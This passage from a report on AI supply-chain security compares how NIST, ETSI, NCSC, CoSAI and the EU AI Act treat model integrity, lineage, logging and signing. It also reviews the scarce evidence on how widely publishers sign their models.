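NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader, covering the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It is meant to help a company set priorities within its existing security programme. The profile is still preliminary, so those priorities could change.

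ETSI is more specific about what each party has to do, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. These are some of its provisions that bear on the five objectives:

| Objective | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact integrity | Developers publish hashes of the model components they share | Developers log changes to system prompts and configuration |
| Lineage | Developers document where public training data came from and how they used it | The record includes each source's address and the date of collection |
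| Deployment reproducibility | Organisations track and control versions of their assets | Operators can restore a known good state |
| Controlled runtime behaviour | The AI system gets only the permissions it needs on other systems | Designers include ways for people to oversee the system |
| Security observability | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs for attacks and unexpected behaviour |

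Two of these choices are weak. ETSI requires hashes so that recipients can verify a component's authenticity, but it doesn't require a signature. If an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, the replacement file will pass the check. ETSI also requires organisations to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. A company could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs, even if they contained everything needed to detect an attack. The separate requirement to create and test an incident plan partly makes up for this.

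ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls EN 304 223 the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. The standard's formal effect is mainly European. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies do not have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

NCSC says explicitly that its principles are not a checklist and that some won't apply to every organisation. That makes them useful for discussing threats but hard to audit. CoSAI's three maturity levels are easier to turn into a plan, although they cover only signing:

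1. A signature links the model's contents to the identity of its creator.
2. Linked signatures connect the model to its parent models and other dependencies.
3. Signed records describe how someone made the model, and software uses them to decide whether it may run.

The coding-assistant team can reach level 1 by itself for the files it approves. It can't build a complete level 2 chain because the person who quantized the GGUF file left no signed record. CoSAI expects such gaps and recommends keeping whatever verification is possible. The team could, for example, accept an unsigned parent model only after extra review and mark its origin as unknown. The insurer can't reach any level for a model it never receives. A laboratory can reach level 3 because it runs every step.

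Article 15 of the EU AI Act is useful mainly because it treats accuracy and security as separate requirements. High-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a high test score alone doesn't satisfy the article. Where appropriate, providers must also address attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't prescribe signed manifests, lineage records or any other particular control.

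The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A program that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while an internal coding assistant would not. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### How widely publishers sign their models

There is little evidence on how widely model signing has been adopted. The clearest example is NVIDIA, which signs every new model in its NGC catalogue. In an account that CoSAI published, NVIDIA describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this. By contrast, Fogel and colleagues report that the GGUF files on Hugging Face are unsigned. Neither finding gives a signing rate for open-weight models in general.

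Figures for provenance are scarcer still. The nearest measurement comes from Pape and colleagues, who found that among research papers that shared no code, only 36% named the serving program. Researchers have different incentives from companies, but naming a program is far easier than signing a full lineage record. If most of these papers omit even the name, complete provenance records are probably rare.

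Counting signatures would also overstate the protection they give, because a signature protects only users who check it. NVIDIA's figure covers the models it signed, and CoSAI gives no figure for how many users check the signatures.

A company can use its loading records to calculate the share of model loads that passed a signature check. If 9,400 out of 10,000 loads passed, the rate is 94%, and the team should find out which servers made the other 600. Some may be test machines that nobody added to the signature-checking system, but an attacker would look for machines like these.
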